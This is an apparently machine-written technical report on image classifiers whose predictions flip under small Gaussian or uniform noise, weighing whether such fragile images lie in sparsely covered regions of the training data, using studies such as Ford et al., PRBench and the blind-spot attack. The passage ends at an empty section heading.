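# Fragile predictions and low-density regions of the data distribution

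## Noise sensitivity, data density and under-training defined

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "miniature poodle". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the ones people gave to a large set of example pictures, and the network then labels new pictures. For some ordinary pictures the label is unstable. Adding a little random noise to the pixels changes it, even though a person would still name the same object.

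In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network on copies of a panda photograph with random noise added. The network had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 20 of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. It made the photograph slightly grainy but didn't hide anything about the animal. The network classified about one noisy copy in a thousand as "miniature poodle".

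One hypothesis is that such pictures lie in low-density regions of the data distribution, so the training set had too few similar examples for the network to learn a reliable boundary there. The panda example alone is not evidence for this, because Ford and colleagues did not measure density.

### Boundary, margin and the two rates

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier $f$ divides this space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the surface between regions with different labels, and a picture's margin is the straight-line distance from its point to the nearest part of that boundary.

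Many papers define "margin" differently. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026), for example, defines it as the gap between the network's raw scores (logits) for the winning class and the runner-up. The two quantities can disagree because a wide gap in scores can close over a very short distance if the scores change steeply. In this report, "margin" without an adjective means the distance, and "logit margin" means the gap in scores.

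Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel value, drawn separately from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, sigma, sets the strength of the noise, and about two thirds of the values change by less than sigma. Sigma depends on the pixel scale (0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 20.4 on a scale from 0 to 255), and every sigma here refers to the scale from 0 to 1.

The flip rate of a picture $x$ is the probability that noise $\delta$ of this kind changes the network's own label:

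$$\text{flip rate}(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\big].$$

The noise error rate compares the noisy prediction with the true label $y$ instead:

$$\text{noise error rate}(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\delta) \neq y\big].$$

The flip rate and the noise error rate are equal for a picture that the network labels correctly without noise, but they can differ for a picture it mislabels. If a network calls a clean photograph of a panda an "indri" (a lemur) and gives the same label to every noisy copy, the flip rate is zero because the label never changes, and the noise error rate is 100 per cent because the label is always wrong.

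Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses "flip probability" for the flip rate averaged over many pictures, and "flip rate" for that average divided by the average of AlexNet, an older network. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines "probabilistic robustness" by agreement with the true label, but then describes it as the probability that the prediction stays the same. That description is right only for pictures that were classified correctly before the noise was added.

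A fragile image is a natural, unmodified picture whose flip rate for a given model exceeds a stated threshold at a stated sigma. The model must be specified because another network may be steady on the same picture. Poodle predictions alone give the panda a flip rate of at least 0.1 per cent, so it is fragile for that network at a threshold of 0.05 per cent but may not be at 10 per cent. Low thresholds also take many samples to check. If the true flip rate is 0.1 per cent, a test of 100 noisy copies will show no flips about nine times in ten.

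### Why random noise is not an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to cause an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the difference between random noise and adversarial perturbations as average case versus worst case. With random noise, one measures how often the label changes, while with an attack, one searches for any nearby point where it does.

The noise that Ford and colleagues added to the panda image had a typical length of 31.4, measured as straight-line distance in pixel space. A targeted attack produced a wrong label at a distance of 0.189, and an untargeted one changed the label to "indri" at 0.024, more than a thousand times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy.

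The reason is geometric. Noise in $n$ dimensions has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which grows with the number of pixels, but its push in any single direction is only a bell-curve draw with standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $n$ is. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance $d$. What matters then is the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary; nearly all the rest runs parallel to it and has no effect. The label flips when that one part exceeds $d$, which gives

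$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the flip rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For $\sigma = 0.08$ and $\mu = 0.001$ the formula puts the boundary at about 0.25, not far from the 0.189 at which the targeted attack succeeded.

Real boundaries need not be flat. If the border with "indri" were flat too, a distance of 0.024 would send about 38 per cent of the noisy copies across it. Ford and colleagues report only the share that became poodles, so either noise changes the panda's label far more often than that share indicates, or the "indri" region is a thin sliver that random noise seldom hits. Such a sliver would be a serious weakness against an attacker but would barely affect the flip rate. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) had earlier reported a similar pattern in two networks, which kept their labels on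 the original pictures remarkably well under Gaussian noise but still had adversarial images.

Low density was first proposed as an explanation for adversarial attacks. Szegedy and co-workers suggested in 2013, in a passage that *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016) quotes, that adversarial examples are "of extremely low probability" yet lie close to virtually every test case. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) describes a variant in which the attack pushes a picture off the thin set that natural images occupy, into regions that no training example could have come from. Both ideas concern the altered picture, whereas the hypothesis about fragile images concerns the clean one. Strong independent noise is rare in photographs, so noisy copies of almost any picture are improbable, including copies of pictures whose predictions stay stable. The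 low density of the noisy copies therefore cannot explain why the prediction changes for one picture and not for another.

### What a probability density is

The chance that a person is exactly 170 centimetres tall, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero, but the chance of a height between 169.5 and 170.5 centimetres is positive. Dividing that chance by the width of the interval gives a density, measured in probability per centimetre. For pictures, the interval becomes a small region of pixel space, and the density is probability per unit of volume. The data distribution is the imagined source of the training pictures, and its density at a picture indicates how much probability lies close by.

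Densities over thousands of dimensions are extremely large or small numbers, so people report either the logarithm or bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. Fewer bits mean a higher density. Nobody knows the true density of natural images, so every published figure comes from a model fitted to examples.

A density also depends on the coordinates. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, write out the standard rule for a reversible map $z = g(x)$ from pixels to some other description of the picture:

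$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(z) + \log\left|\det J_g(x)\right|.$$

Here $p_0$ is the density in the new coordinates, and the last term measures how much the map stretches volume around $x$. If the map stretches some neighbourhoods more than others, a picture can rank high in density in one set of coordinates and low in the other, even though the data are the same.

### Three things "low density" can mean

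Low density over pixels is the literal sense: little probability per unit of volume around the picture, when every pixel value counts equally.

Before a network outputs a label, it reduces the picture to a shorter list of numbers, called features, and it treats pictures with similar features similarly. A picture has low density in feature space when few other pictures have features close to its own. This density depends on the network. Because the map from pixels to features usually discards information, two pictures with very different backgrounds can have the same features.

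A picture is poorly covered when few training examples resemble it in the respects that matter for its class. Coverage depends on the finite training set and the task, and assessing it takes some judgement about which respects matter. The hypothesis relies on this notion of coverage. An under-trained region is a part of input space where poor coverage makes the learned boundary unreliable and more data would improve it.

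*Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) has a toy case with two classes and a single input dimension. The classifier estimates the probability of a class at $x$ from the share of nearby training examples that belong to it. The expected number of neighbours is the size of the training set times the density times the width of the neighbourhood. On the true boundary, where the classes are equally likely, an estimate from $k$ neighbours has a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, which is 5 percentage points with 100 neighbours and 25 with four. The learned boundary is therefore less stable where the density is low. Density and coverage coincide in this case because the only dimension is also the one relevant to the label. They can differ for photographs, which have thousands of dimensions, most of them with little to do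 with the label.

A hypothetical training set for identifying dog breeds contains 5,000 photographs of Labradors, half against a plain backdrop and half in dense foliage, and 20 photographs of otterhounds, a rare breed.

| New photograph | Density over pixels | Density in feature space | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador, plain backdrop | high | high | good |
| Labrador, dense foliage | low | high if the features ignore the background | good |
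| Otterhound, plain backdrop | high | low if the features separate the breeds | poor |

The foliage row is surprising because Labradors in foliage are not rare here. But leaves can fall in so many arrangements that the probability of "Labrador in foliage" is spread across a huge number of pictures, and each one gets very little. On a plain backdrop, each pixel nearly determines its neighbours, so a similar amount of probability fits into a far smaller volume. The two cases differ in effective dimensionality, the number of directions in which a picture can vary at a given noise scale and still be probable.

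Fitted models show the same pattern as the table. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test pictures by estimated density under several kinds of network and found that smooth, plain pictures ranked highest and busy, textured ones lowest. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same for 12,000 computer-generated pictures, where likelihood "heavily prefers simple images with clean backgrounds". Neither result depends on how common the subject of a picture is.

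Searching for under-trained pictures by pixel density would find the Labrador in the leaves and miss the otterhound. Feature density would work better if the features separate breeds, but if they group all dogs together, the otterhound will be close to many Labradors and look well covered. The Labrador's coverage can also be misjudged. If the leaves hide half the dog, the relevant examples are half-hidden Labradors, which may be few.

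*The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) gives a real case. Its "blind spots" are valid pictures in thinly populated parts of the training data, and distance from the training examples in the network's own features is the yardstick. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, simply rescaling and shifting the pixel values was enough to produce them. A slightly dimmer 7 is no more complicated than the original and any reader knows it for a 7, yet it can lie far from the training digits as the network represents them. (The vulnerability in that work was to attacks, not to random noise.)

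### Three claims in one hypothesis

Showing that fragile images exist requires taking clean, natural pictures, making many noisy copies of each, and counting how often the model's prediction flips for each picture. An average across pictures is not enough, because a mean flip rate of 5 per cent could come from every picture flipping one time in twenty or from one picture in twenty flipping every time. Only the second case gives a distinct group of fragile images to explain.

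*Fragile images lie in low-density regions.* Supporting this claim requires showing that fragile images have lower density than steady ones, preferably within the same class, and stating which of the three meanings the density measurement captures. If the density comes from the features of the classifier being tested, the result is harder to interpret, because a quirk of that network could produce both the low density and the flips.

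Correlation alone can't establish whether a lack of training data in low-density regions causes the fragility. A picture of a dog in foliage has low pixel density, but the dog may also be half hidden, which could be what makes the label unstable. A direct test would be to add training pictures of the kind that flips, retrain, and check whether flip rates on new pictures of that kind fall more than they do after adding the same number of unrelated pictures. Retraining disagreement, which is how often networks trained the same way on different samples or random seeds label a picture differently, is weaker evidence. Scarce data should make the decision boundary vary between runs, but networks can also share a mistake.

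Claims about where fragile predictions occur are easy to confuse with claims about why they occur there. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how training data affect robustness to attacks, make both claims in one sentence. They report that adversarial examples are common in low-density regions and explain that models cannot learn accurate boundaries from few samples. The explanation is plausible, but it could be wrong even if the claim about location is right.

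There are two main explanations for why predictions on some images are fragile. The under-training view is that the training set has too few similar images to determine the decision boundary well, and that adding more would make the predictions more stable. The boundary view is that fragile images lie close to a decision boundary, often because they are ambiguous between two classes, and that many would stay fragile however much data were added.

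Kalita and Singh prove that a prediction can flip only if the logit margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the change in the scores. For the runner-up to overtake the top class, the top class's fall and the runner-up's rise must together close the gap between them. Both sides can accept this result, which holds for any classifier and any picture, whether or not the training data cover it well. They disagree about why the boundary runs so close to these particular pictures, and whether more training data would move it.

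## How often small random noise changes the predicted class

If a classifier labels $k$ out of $N$ noisy copies of a picture differently from the clean picture, the estimated flip rate is $k/N$. This estimate has a sampling error. For example, ten flips in 1,000 copies give an estimate of 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent.

A count of zero needs more care. If the true flip rate is $p$, all $N$ copies keep their label with probability $(1-p)^N$. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

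$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

For 1,000 copies the bound is 0.3 per cent, so a picture that keeps its predicted class in all of them could still change class once in every 400 tries. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 copies, and 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000. Ford and colleagues found a rate below 0.3 per cent for one CIFAR-10 picture, whose predicted class changed to "frog" in 0.21 per cent of the noisy copies under noise of sigma 0.04. A test with 1,000 copies would find no such change about one time in eight.

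A simpler method is to call a picture fragile if any of its copies flips, but then the share of fragile pictures depends on the number of copies. Suppose every picture in a test set had a flip rate of 0.05 per cent. About 5 per cent of the pictures would show a flip with 100 copies each, 39 per cent with 1,000 copies, and nearly all with 10,000.

### The cost of sampling, and a shortcut

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define a picture's average-case robustness as one minus its flip rate. They found that, for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the sampled estimate took about 10,000 noisy copies per picture to settle. Fifty CIFAR-10 pictures took 20 minutes on a graphics processor, so the full test set of 10,000 pictures would take nearly three days.

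Their shortcut calculates the rate from the network's scores and slopes. For each rival class $i$, let $g_i(x)$ be the gap between the raw score of the predicted class and that of the rival. Dividing the gap by how steeply it changes with the pixels gives the distance to the rival's region, if the boundary is flat. Dividing again by sigma expresses that distance in units of the noise:

$$z_i = \frac{g_i(x)}{\sigma\,\lVert\nabla g_i(x)\rVert}.$$

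With a single rival class, this is the flat-boundary formula from the panda example, solved for the flip rate. In CIFAR-10, the predicted class has nine rivals, and adding up their flip rates would count some noisy copies twice, because one copy can cross two boundaries at once. Han and colleagues avoid this by using a bell curve in several dimensions whose correlations reflect the angles between the boundaries.

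The formula is exact for a linear classifier. For a neural network it is an approximation that gets worse as sigma grows, because the boundary can curve more over larger distances. A refined version averages the gaps and slopes over a few noisy copies of the picture. Five copies are enough, and the 50 pictures then take six seconds instead of 20 minutes. Han and colleagues found that this version tracked the sampled rates more closely than the plain one did.

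However, the shortcut is hard to verify when flips are very rare. An estimate of 0.01 per cent depends heavily on the assumption that the boundary is flat, and 10,000 sampled copies would contain only about one flip to check it against.

The way the noisy copies are stored can also matter a great deal. Ford and colleagues tested a network that had trained on noisy ImageNet pictures, using the strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich. The network labelled 57 per cent of the pictures correctly when the noise was added to the pixel values in memory, and 10 per cent when it was tested on the benchmark's published files, which have the same kind of noise but are compressed as JPEGs. The compression leaves traces that a person can hardly see, so a flip rate measured on compressed files partly reflects the compression.

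### Ford and colleagues' count for every test picture

Ford and colleagues computed a noise error rate for each picture in the CIFAR-10 test set, using a network trained on noisy pictures and tested at sigma 0.1. About 40 per cent of the pictures had a noise error rate of at least one in a thousand. Ford and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy under noise was clearly not due entirely to a few pictures with very high error rates.

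The 40 per cent figure counts pictures by their error rate under noise, not by how often noise changes the predicted class, so it includes pictures that the network gets wrong without any noise. In the same work, networks of the same design labelled 90.4 per cent of noisy test pictures correctly when trained and tested at sigma 0.075, and 77.5 per cent at sigma 0.15. The error rate at sigma 0.1 is presumably between 10 and 22 per cent, and pictures that the network gets wrong on practically every noisy copy can't make up a larger share of the test set than that. That leaves at least about a sixth of the test pictures that the network must get wrong on some noisy copies and right on others.

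An error rate of one in a thousand is also a low threshold, since a picture that only just reaches it still gets the right label 999 times out of 1,000. The averages show that many pictures are far above it. If the overall error rate is at least 10 per cent and the steadiest 60 per cent of pictures contribute almost nothing to it, the other 40 per cent must have an average error rate of about 24 per cent or more. The count therefore supports Ford and colleagues' claim that errors occur around many pictures, though the errors probably aren't spread evenly among those pictures.

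These figures date from 2019 and describe networks of that time. The network was also trained with noise, which usually makes predictions more stable, so an ordinary network of the same design would probably have done worse at this sigma.

### How the threshold changes the answer

*PRBench*, the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, reports the share of fragile images at several thresholds. For each network, they took the CIFAR-10 test images it labelled correctly without noise, made 100 noisy copies of each, and counted the copies it still labelled correctly. Since the network labelled all the original images correctly, any error on a copy means the predicted class changed.

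The table below uses uniform rather than Gaussian noise, which moves each pixel value up or down by a random amount of at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its standard deviation is about 0.018, less than a fifth of the sigma in Ford and colleagues' count. ResNet-18 is a common mid-sized network, and adversarial training means training on attacked pictures. The two vision transformers, a newer design, were trained on other pictures before CIFAR-10.

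| Network | Accuracy without noise | Flip rate above 10% | Flip rate above 5% | Flip rate above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard training | 94.9% | 5.0% of pictures | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| ResNet-18, trained on uniform noise | 94.2% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 83.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Small vision transformer (ViT-S) | 95.1% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Large vision transformer (ViT-L) | 98.5% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.7% |

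For the standard ResNet-18, one in twenty or one in ten images is fragile, depending on the threshold. The benchmark can't use a much lower threshold, because 100 copies are too few to detect a flip rate of 0.1 per cent. Even the 1 per cent column is less reliable than the 10 per cent column, because an image with a true flip rate of 2 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of flipping at most once in 100 copies and being counted as steady.

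The same data show that a minority of images accounts for most of the flips under weak noise. The standard ResNet-18 has an average flip rate of 2.4 per cent at this noise level. Nine tenths of the images have a measured flip rate of at most 1 per cent, so they contribute at most 0.9 of those 2.4 percentage points. The remaining tenth contributes more than 60 per cent of all flips and has an average flip rate of at least 14 per cent.

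Under stronger noise, the same network's average flip rate rises to 24 per cent when pixel values move by up to 0.08, and to 53 per cent at 0.12. (Gaussian noise at the same nominal setting of 0.08 is harsher and flips 38 per cent.) A small group of pictures could not produce an average of 53 per cent, because even if a tenth of the pictures flipped every time, they would contribute only 10 points. A study comparing fragile images with steady ones therefore needs fairly weak noise. Otherwise most pictures end up in the fragile group, leaving few steady ones for comparison.

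The flip count leaves out pictures that a network labels wrongly without noise. The adversarially trained network seems to do best on this count partly because it labels only 83.8 per cent of the clean pictures correctly, and many of the pictures left out are presumably hard ones that would have flipped. Multiplying each network's accuracy by the share of its correctly labelled pictures that stay within a 1 per cent flip rate gives the share of all test pictures that meet both conditions. At the weakest noise level, that share is 82 per cent for adversarial training, 85 per cent for standard training and 89 per cent for training on uniform noise. The adversarially trained network is therefore the worst of the three at that level, although it holds up far better under stronger noise.

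Accuracy on clean pictures is a poor guide to stability. The small vision transformer and the standard ResNet-18 are almost equally accurate on clean pictures, but the transformer has fewer fragile images, and the difference grows with the noise. When pixel values move by up to 0.12, the transformer's average flip rate is 14 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the ResNet-18.

The under-training view predicts roughly this result, because the transformer was trained on more images. But the transformer also has a different design and about twice as many parameters, so the comparison can't show which difference made it steadier. Fragility can't be a fixed property of an image, though, because noise evidently changes the predicted class of many images for one network but not the other.

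### Why another experiment found so few flips

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, by Sutton and colleagues, seems to reach the opposite result. It reports that large random perturbations mostly don't change a network's label, even where a tiny adversarial one does.

They trained a separate small network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplane against cat. For each picture that the network labelled correctly, they computed the direction in which the network's error grew fastest and looked for the shortest step in that direction that changed the label. If they found one, they drew 2,000 random perturbations and scaled them to one, two, five and ten times the length of that step. Drawing the perturbations from a ball instead of a Gaussian distribution makes little difference, because in thousands of dimensions nearly all of a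 ball's volume lies close to its surface, so almost every perturbation had close to the full length. A picture counted as susceptible if any of its 2,000 perturbations changed the label.

When the random noise was five times the length of the attack, "typically fewer than 5% of images" were susceptible. The median was 2.6 per cent in a representative set of CIFAR-10 pairs, and the figure ranged from 0.1 to 16.6 per cent over all 45 pairs. The median was higher for German traffic signs (5.1 per cent) and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing (13.4 per cent). When the noise was ten times the length of the attack, the three medians were 41, 36 and 57 per cent.

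The figures of "fewer than 5 per cent" and Ford and colleagues' 40 per cent could both be right. A picture with a flip rate of one in a thousand has an 86 per cent chance of flipping at least once in 2,000 draws, so both experiments have a similarly low threshold for counting a picture, and the threshold does not explain the gap. The experiments also differ in smaller ways. A network with two classes has fewer boundaries to cross than one with ten, and Sutton and colleagues leave out pictures that the network mislabels or that their attack could not flip.

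The experiments differ mainly in how they set the noise strength. Ford and colleagues used the same sigma for every picture. Sutton and colleagues scaled the noise to each picture's attack, so pictures that are easier to attack get fainter noise. This scaling removes much of the variation that makes some pictures fragile under a fixed sigma.

Two of the 45 class pairs show the effect. Cats and dogs are the hardest pair, with a test accuracy of 82.6 per cent, and the average attack on them has a length of only 0.35. Noise of five times that length, spread over 3,072 pixel values, has a standard deviation of about 0.03 per value, and only 1.0 per cent of the pictures were susceptible to it. For aeroplanes and trucks, the test accuracy was 95.4 per cent and the average attack length was 1.25. The noise for this pair has a standard deviation of about 0.11, and 16.6 per cent of the pictures were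 susceptible, the highest figure of any pair. Cats and dogs therefore appear to be one of the steadiest pairs, although the networks confuse them most often. If the noise had the same standard deviation for both pairs, the order would probably be reversed.

The two results are therefore compatible. Ford and colleagues counted how many pictures have errors at a given strength of noise, and the hypothesis about fragile images depends on that count. Sutton and colleagues found that random directions are much less effective than chosen ones. Even among susceptible pictures, few of the random perturbations changed the label. In two examples with perturbations ten times as long as the attack, 4.15 per cent changed the label of a cat and 0.2 per cent changed that of an aeroplane.

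The number of pixels also matters, because only about 1/55 of the noise's length points in any one direction for a CIFAR-10 picture, and about 1/388 for an ImageNet picture of the usual size. For two ready-made ImageNet networks, Sutton and colleagues found that only 2.5 and 1.4 per cent of attackable pictures were susceptible to noise ten times the length of the attack, compared with 41 per cent for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are lower because such noise pushes an ImageNet picture only about a seventh as far towards the boundary, relative to the attack, as it pushes a CIFAR-10 picture, so they don't mean that ImageNet pictures are steadier under the same sigma.

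The 41 per cent is surprisingly high. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found its nearest point, noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation would cross the boundary about once in 70 million draws, so 2,000 draws would almost never change the predicted class. Either the boundary bends towards the pictures, or the attack overestimated the distance to it. Overestimation is probably at least part of the reason, because the attack tried only one direction per picture and the boundary may have been closer in another.

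### What the least stable pictures look like

Han and colleagues also used their shortcut to rank the images within each CIFAR-10 class. The least stable images tended to have neutral colours and an object similar in shade to its background. The most stable were bright, with an object that stood out clearly.

To check that stability corresponds to something visible in the picture, they trained a small network to tell stable pictures from unstable ones, and it was right 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of network was right only 58 per cent of the time when trained to separate pictures on which the classifier was highly confident from those on which it was less confident. Confidence here is the probability that a classifier assigns to its own label. It was a poor substitute for a flip rate, partly because the confidence on a clean picture does not depend on sigma.

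Noise also changed a ResNet-18's predictions much less often for frogs than for aeroplanes, and those of a network trained on Fashion-MNIST much less often for sandals than for pullovers. Each dataset has the same number of training pictures for every class, so a shortage of aeroplane pictures can't be the reason. The training data could still cover aeroplanes less well than frogs if aeroplanes vary more in shape, angle or background.

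Low contrast offers a simpler explanation. If a grey aeroplane differs from a grey sky by only 0.1 in brightness, noise of sigma 0.05 is half as large as the difference the network has to detect. The same noise matters much less for a red car on white snow. More training pictures of grey aeroplanes would not make the faint outline stronger, though they might help the network make better use of it.

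Han and colleagues did not estimate densities. However, a picture of a grey aeroplane in an empty sky is smooth and plain, and fitted models tend to give such pictures a high density over pixels. If many fragile images are like this, the hypothesis is wrong about density in that literal sense, though it could still be right about coverage.

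## The case that fragile images lie where training data are sparse

### From low-probability pockets to sparse data

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the idea that adversarial examples have very low probability. They described these examples as "pockets" that an attack can find but random sampling around a picture seldom hits. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are fractions of whole numbers. Every point on the number line has fractions arbitrarily close to it, but a number drawn at random from the line is practically never a fraction.

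Taken literally, the comparison with fractions implies that random noise never changes a label, because a randomly chosen real number is a fraction with probability zero. Pockets of this kind could explain why attacks succeed near almost every picture, but not why random noise changes the labels of fragile images. Szegedy and colleagues compared their attacks with Gaussian noise, but they didn't measure the density of any picture.

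The comparison also does not explain why the pockets would exist. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* points out that it is easy to define a classifier on the number line that treats fractions differently from other numbers, but that this gives no reason to expect training to produce such a strange classifier in a deep network.

Later work mostly continued to study altered images. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack by Zhu and co-workers that moves images towards lower-density regions, so that the same altered image fools several networks. They also describe a defence by Song and co-workers that moves suspicious inputs back to denser regions before classifying them.

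An explicit published statement of the claim about clean photographs and random noise is hard to find. The closest is probably in Xiong and colleagues' survey, which says that a few samples are not enough to learn an accurate boundary. They were explaining adversarial examples, but the same reasoning applies without an attacker, since random noise can also push an image across a badly placed boundary.

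The strongest version of the argument is that a network has too few examples of rare kinds of image to place its boundary well. Photographs of cars, for example, include a few very common kinds and many rare ones, such as cars with the bonnet open. A network sees thousands of examples of the common kinds and a handful of each rare one. It has enough parameters to label nearly all of them correctly in training, but where the examples are few, their accidental details determine where the boundary goes. A new photograph of a car with its bonnet open may get the right label and still happen to lie very close to the boundary. Training on more photographs of open bonnets would move the boundary to a better place, and the label would become stable. Unlike the analogy with the rational numbers, this argument gives a mechanism, and it is simple enough to calculate.

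### A toy model of a misplaced boundary

Suppose that only one direction in pixel space matters and that the ideal boundary lies at distance $m$ from a picture. Training estimates the boundary's position from the $n$ training examples nearby. The estimate has an error $b$, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, because the error of an average shrinks at that rate as measurements are added. The learned boundary then lies at distance $|m+b|$, and the flat-boundary formula gives a flip rate of $\Phi(-|m+b|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $t$.

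Another training run on a fresh sample of pictures would give another $b$. Averaging over many such runs gives

$$\text{mean flip rate} = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,1/n)}\left[\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m+b|}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

The absolute value covers the case in which the error moves the boundary past the picture. The network then mislabels the clean picture, and noise can flip the label back to the correct one, which also counts as a flip.

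The table uses $m = 0.3$ and a sigma of 0.1.

| Nearby training examples | Typical boundary error | Mean flip rate | Retrained networks that mislabel the clean picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.14% | practically none |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.21% | practically none |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.7% | 0.13% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 5.6% | 6.7% |

All four pictures have the same true margin, but the one with 25 nearby examples flips about 40 times as often as the one with 10,000. Coverage makes little difference until the boundary error is about as large as sigma, which here happens at 100 examples. With unlimited data the flip rate would still be 0.135 per cent, because the true boundary is only three sigmas away. (The counts themselves mean little. They depend on the assumption that one example alone would locate the boundary to within about 1 unit of distance.)

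The flip rate averages 5.6 per cent but varies widely between retrained networks. In half of them, the boundary error moves the boundary away from the picture, and the flip rate is below 0.135 per cent. In about 18 per cent, the boundary comes so close to the picture that the flip rate exceeds 10 per cent. So a thinly covered picture that is fragile for one network should often be steady for another trained on fresh data.

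The last column suggests another prediction, which doesn't involve noise. With 25 nearby examples, 6.7 per cent of retrained networks get the clean picture wrong, and two networks picked at random give it different labels 12.5 per cent of the time. With 10,000 examples, their labels almost never differ. If sparse data cause fragility, retrained networks should therefore give fragile images different labels. For a fair test, each network needs fresh training pictures, because networks trained on the same pictures with different random seeds are influenced by the same accidental details and may all put the boundary in the same wrong place.

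Weaker noise makes the contrast sharper. At a sigma of 0.05, the flip rate for 25 examples falls only to 2.6 per cent, while the rate for 10,000 examples falls to about two in a billion. If a test set contained some pictures from sparse regions and many from well-covered ones, nearly all the flips would come from the sparse regions. That fits the benchmark results of Zhang and colleagues, in which a tenth of the pictures produced most of the flips under weak noise. But it isn't strong evidence that fragile pictures lie where training data are sparse, since the boundary view predicts the same pattern.

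The model ignores the fact that neural networks reuse what they learn. A network can learn what wheels and windscreens look like from ordinary cars and apply that to a car with its bonnet open. Far more examples than the near matches could then help to place the boundary, and rare pictures would be less fragile than the table suggests. The model also assumes that boundary errors average to zero over retrainings. If all networks make the same mistake for some other reason, such as classifying by background, neither the flips nor the lack of disagreement would be good evidence about coverage.

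### Attacks succeed more often far from the training data

The most direct measurements come from work on attacks. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Huan Zhang's team tested whether pictures far from the training data are easier to attack. They used a network $h$ to turn each picture into features, and averaged the distances between a test picture $x$ and the five training pictures with the most similar features:

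$$D(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \lVert h(x) - h(x_i) \rVert.$$

$D$ measures distance rather than density. They had tried to estimate a density from the same features, but the estimates worked poorly with hundreds or thousands of features per picture. A large $D$ still indicates sparse data in feature space, because even the five closest examples are fairly far away.

They attacked networks that had undergone adversarial training, and counted only test pictures that the networks labelled correctly. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate tended to rise with distance, and most of the successful attacks were on the most distant pictures. The trend was the same whether the features came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one, so it probably doesn't depend on the attacked network's own features. Averaging the distance over 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours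 instead of five gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

This is good evidence for the hypothesis as it applies to attacks. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training pictures, so a successful attack on a test picture means that the protection didn't carry over to it. Sparse coverage would produce this pattern, with protection failing mostly for pictures that have no similar pictures in the training set. But the evidence is a correlation, and a half-hidden object could make a picture both far from the training data and vulnerable to attack, even if more data didn't help.

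The comparison between whole datasets is much weaker. The divergence in the table below measures how much the training and test pictures of a class differ as groups, and it is zero if they have the same distribution.

| Dataset | Test accuracy | Average distance to training data | Divergence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% | 0.42 | 0.046 | 6.4% |
| MNIST | 98.2% | 0.40 | 0.119 | 9.7% |
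| CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 0.67 | 0.571 | 37.9% |

Huan Zhang's team note that attack success rises with the divergence and doesn't follow accuracy. Fashion-MNIST, for example, is harder than MNIST both to classify and to attack. However, the average distance puts the two datasets in the wrong order. The success rates also aren't really comparable, because the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 on MNIST and about 0.03 on CIFAR-10. With only three datasets, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

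### What happened in the MNIST blind spots

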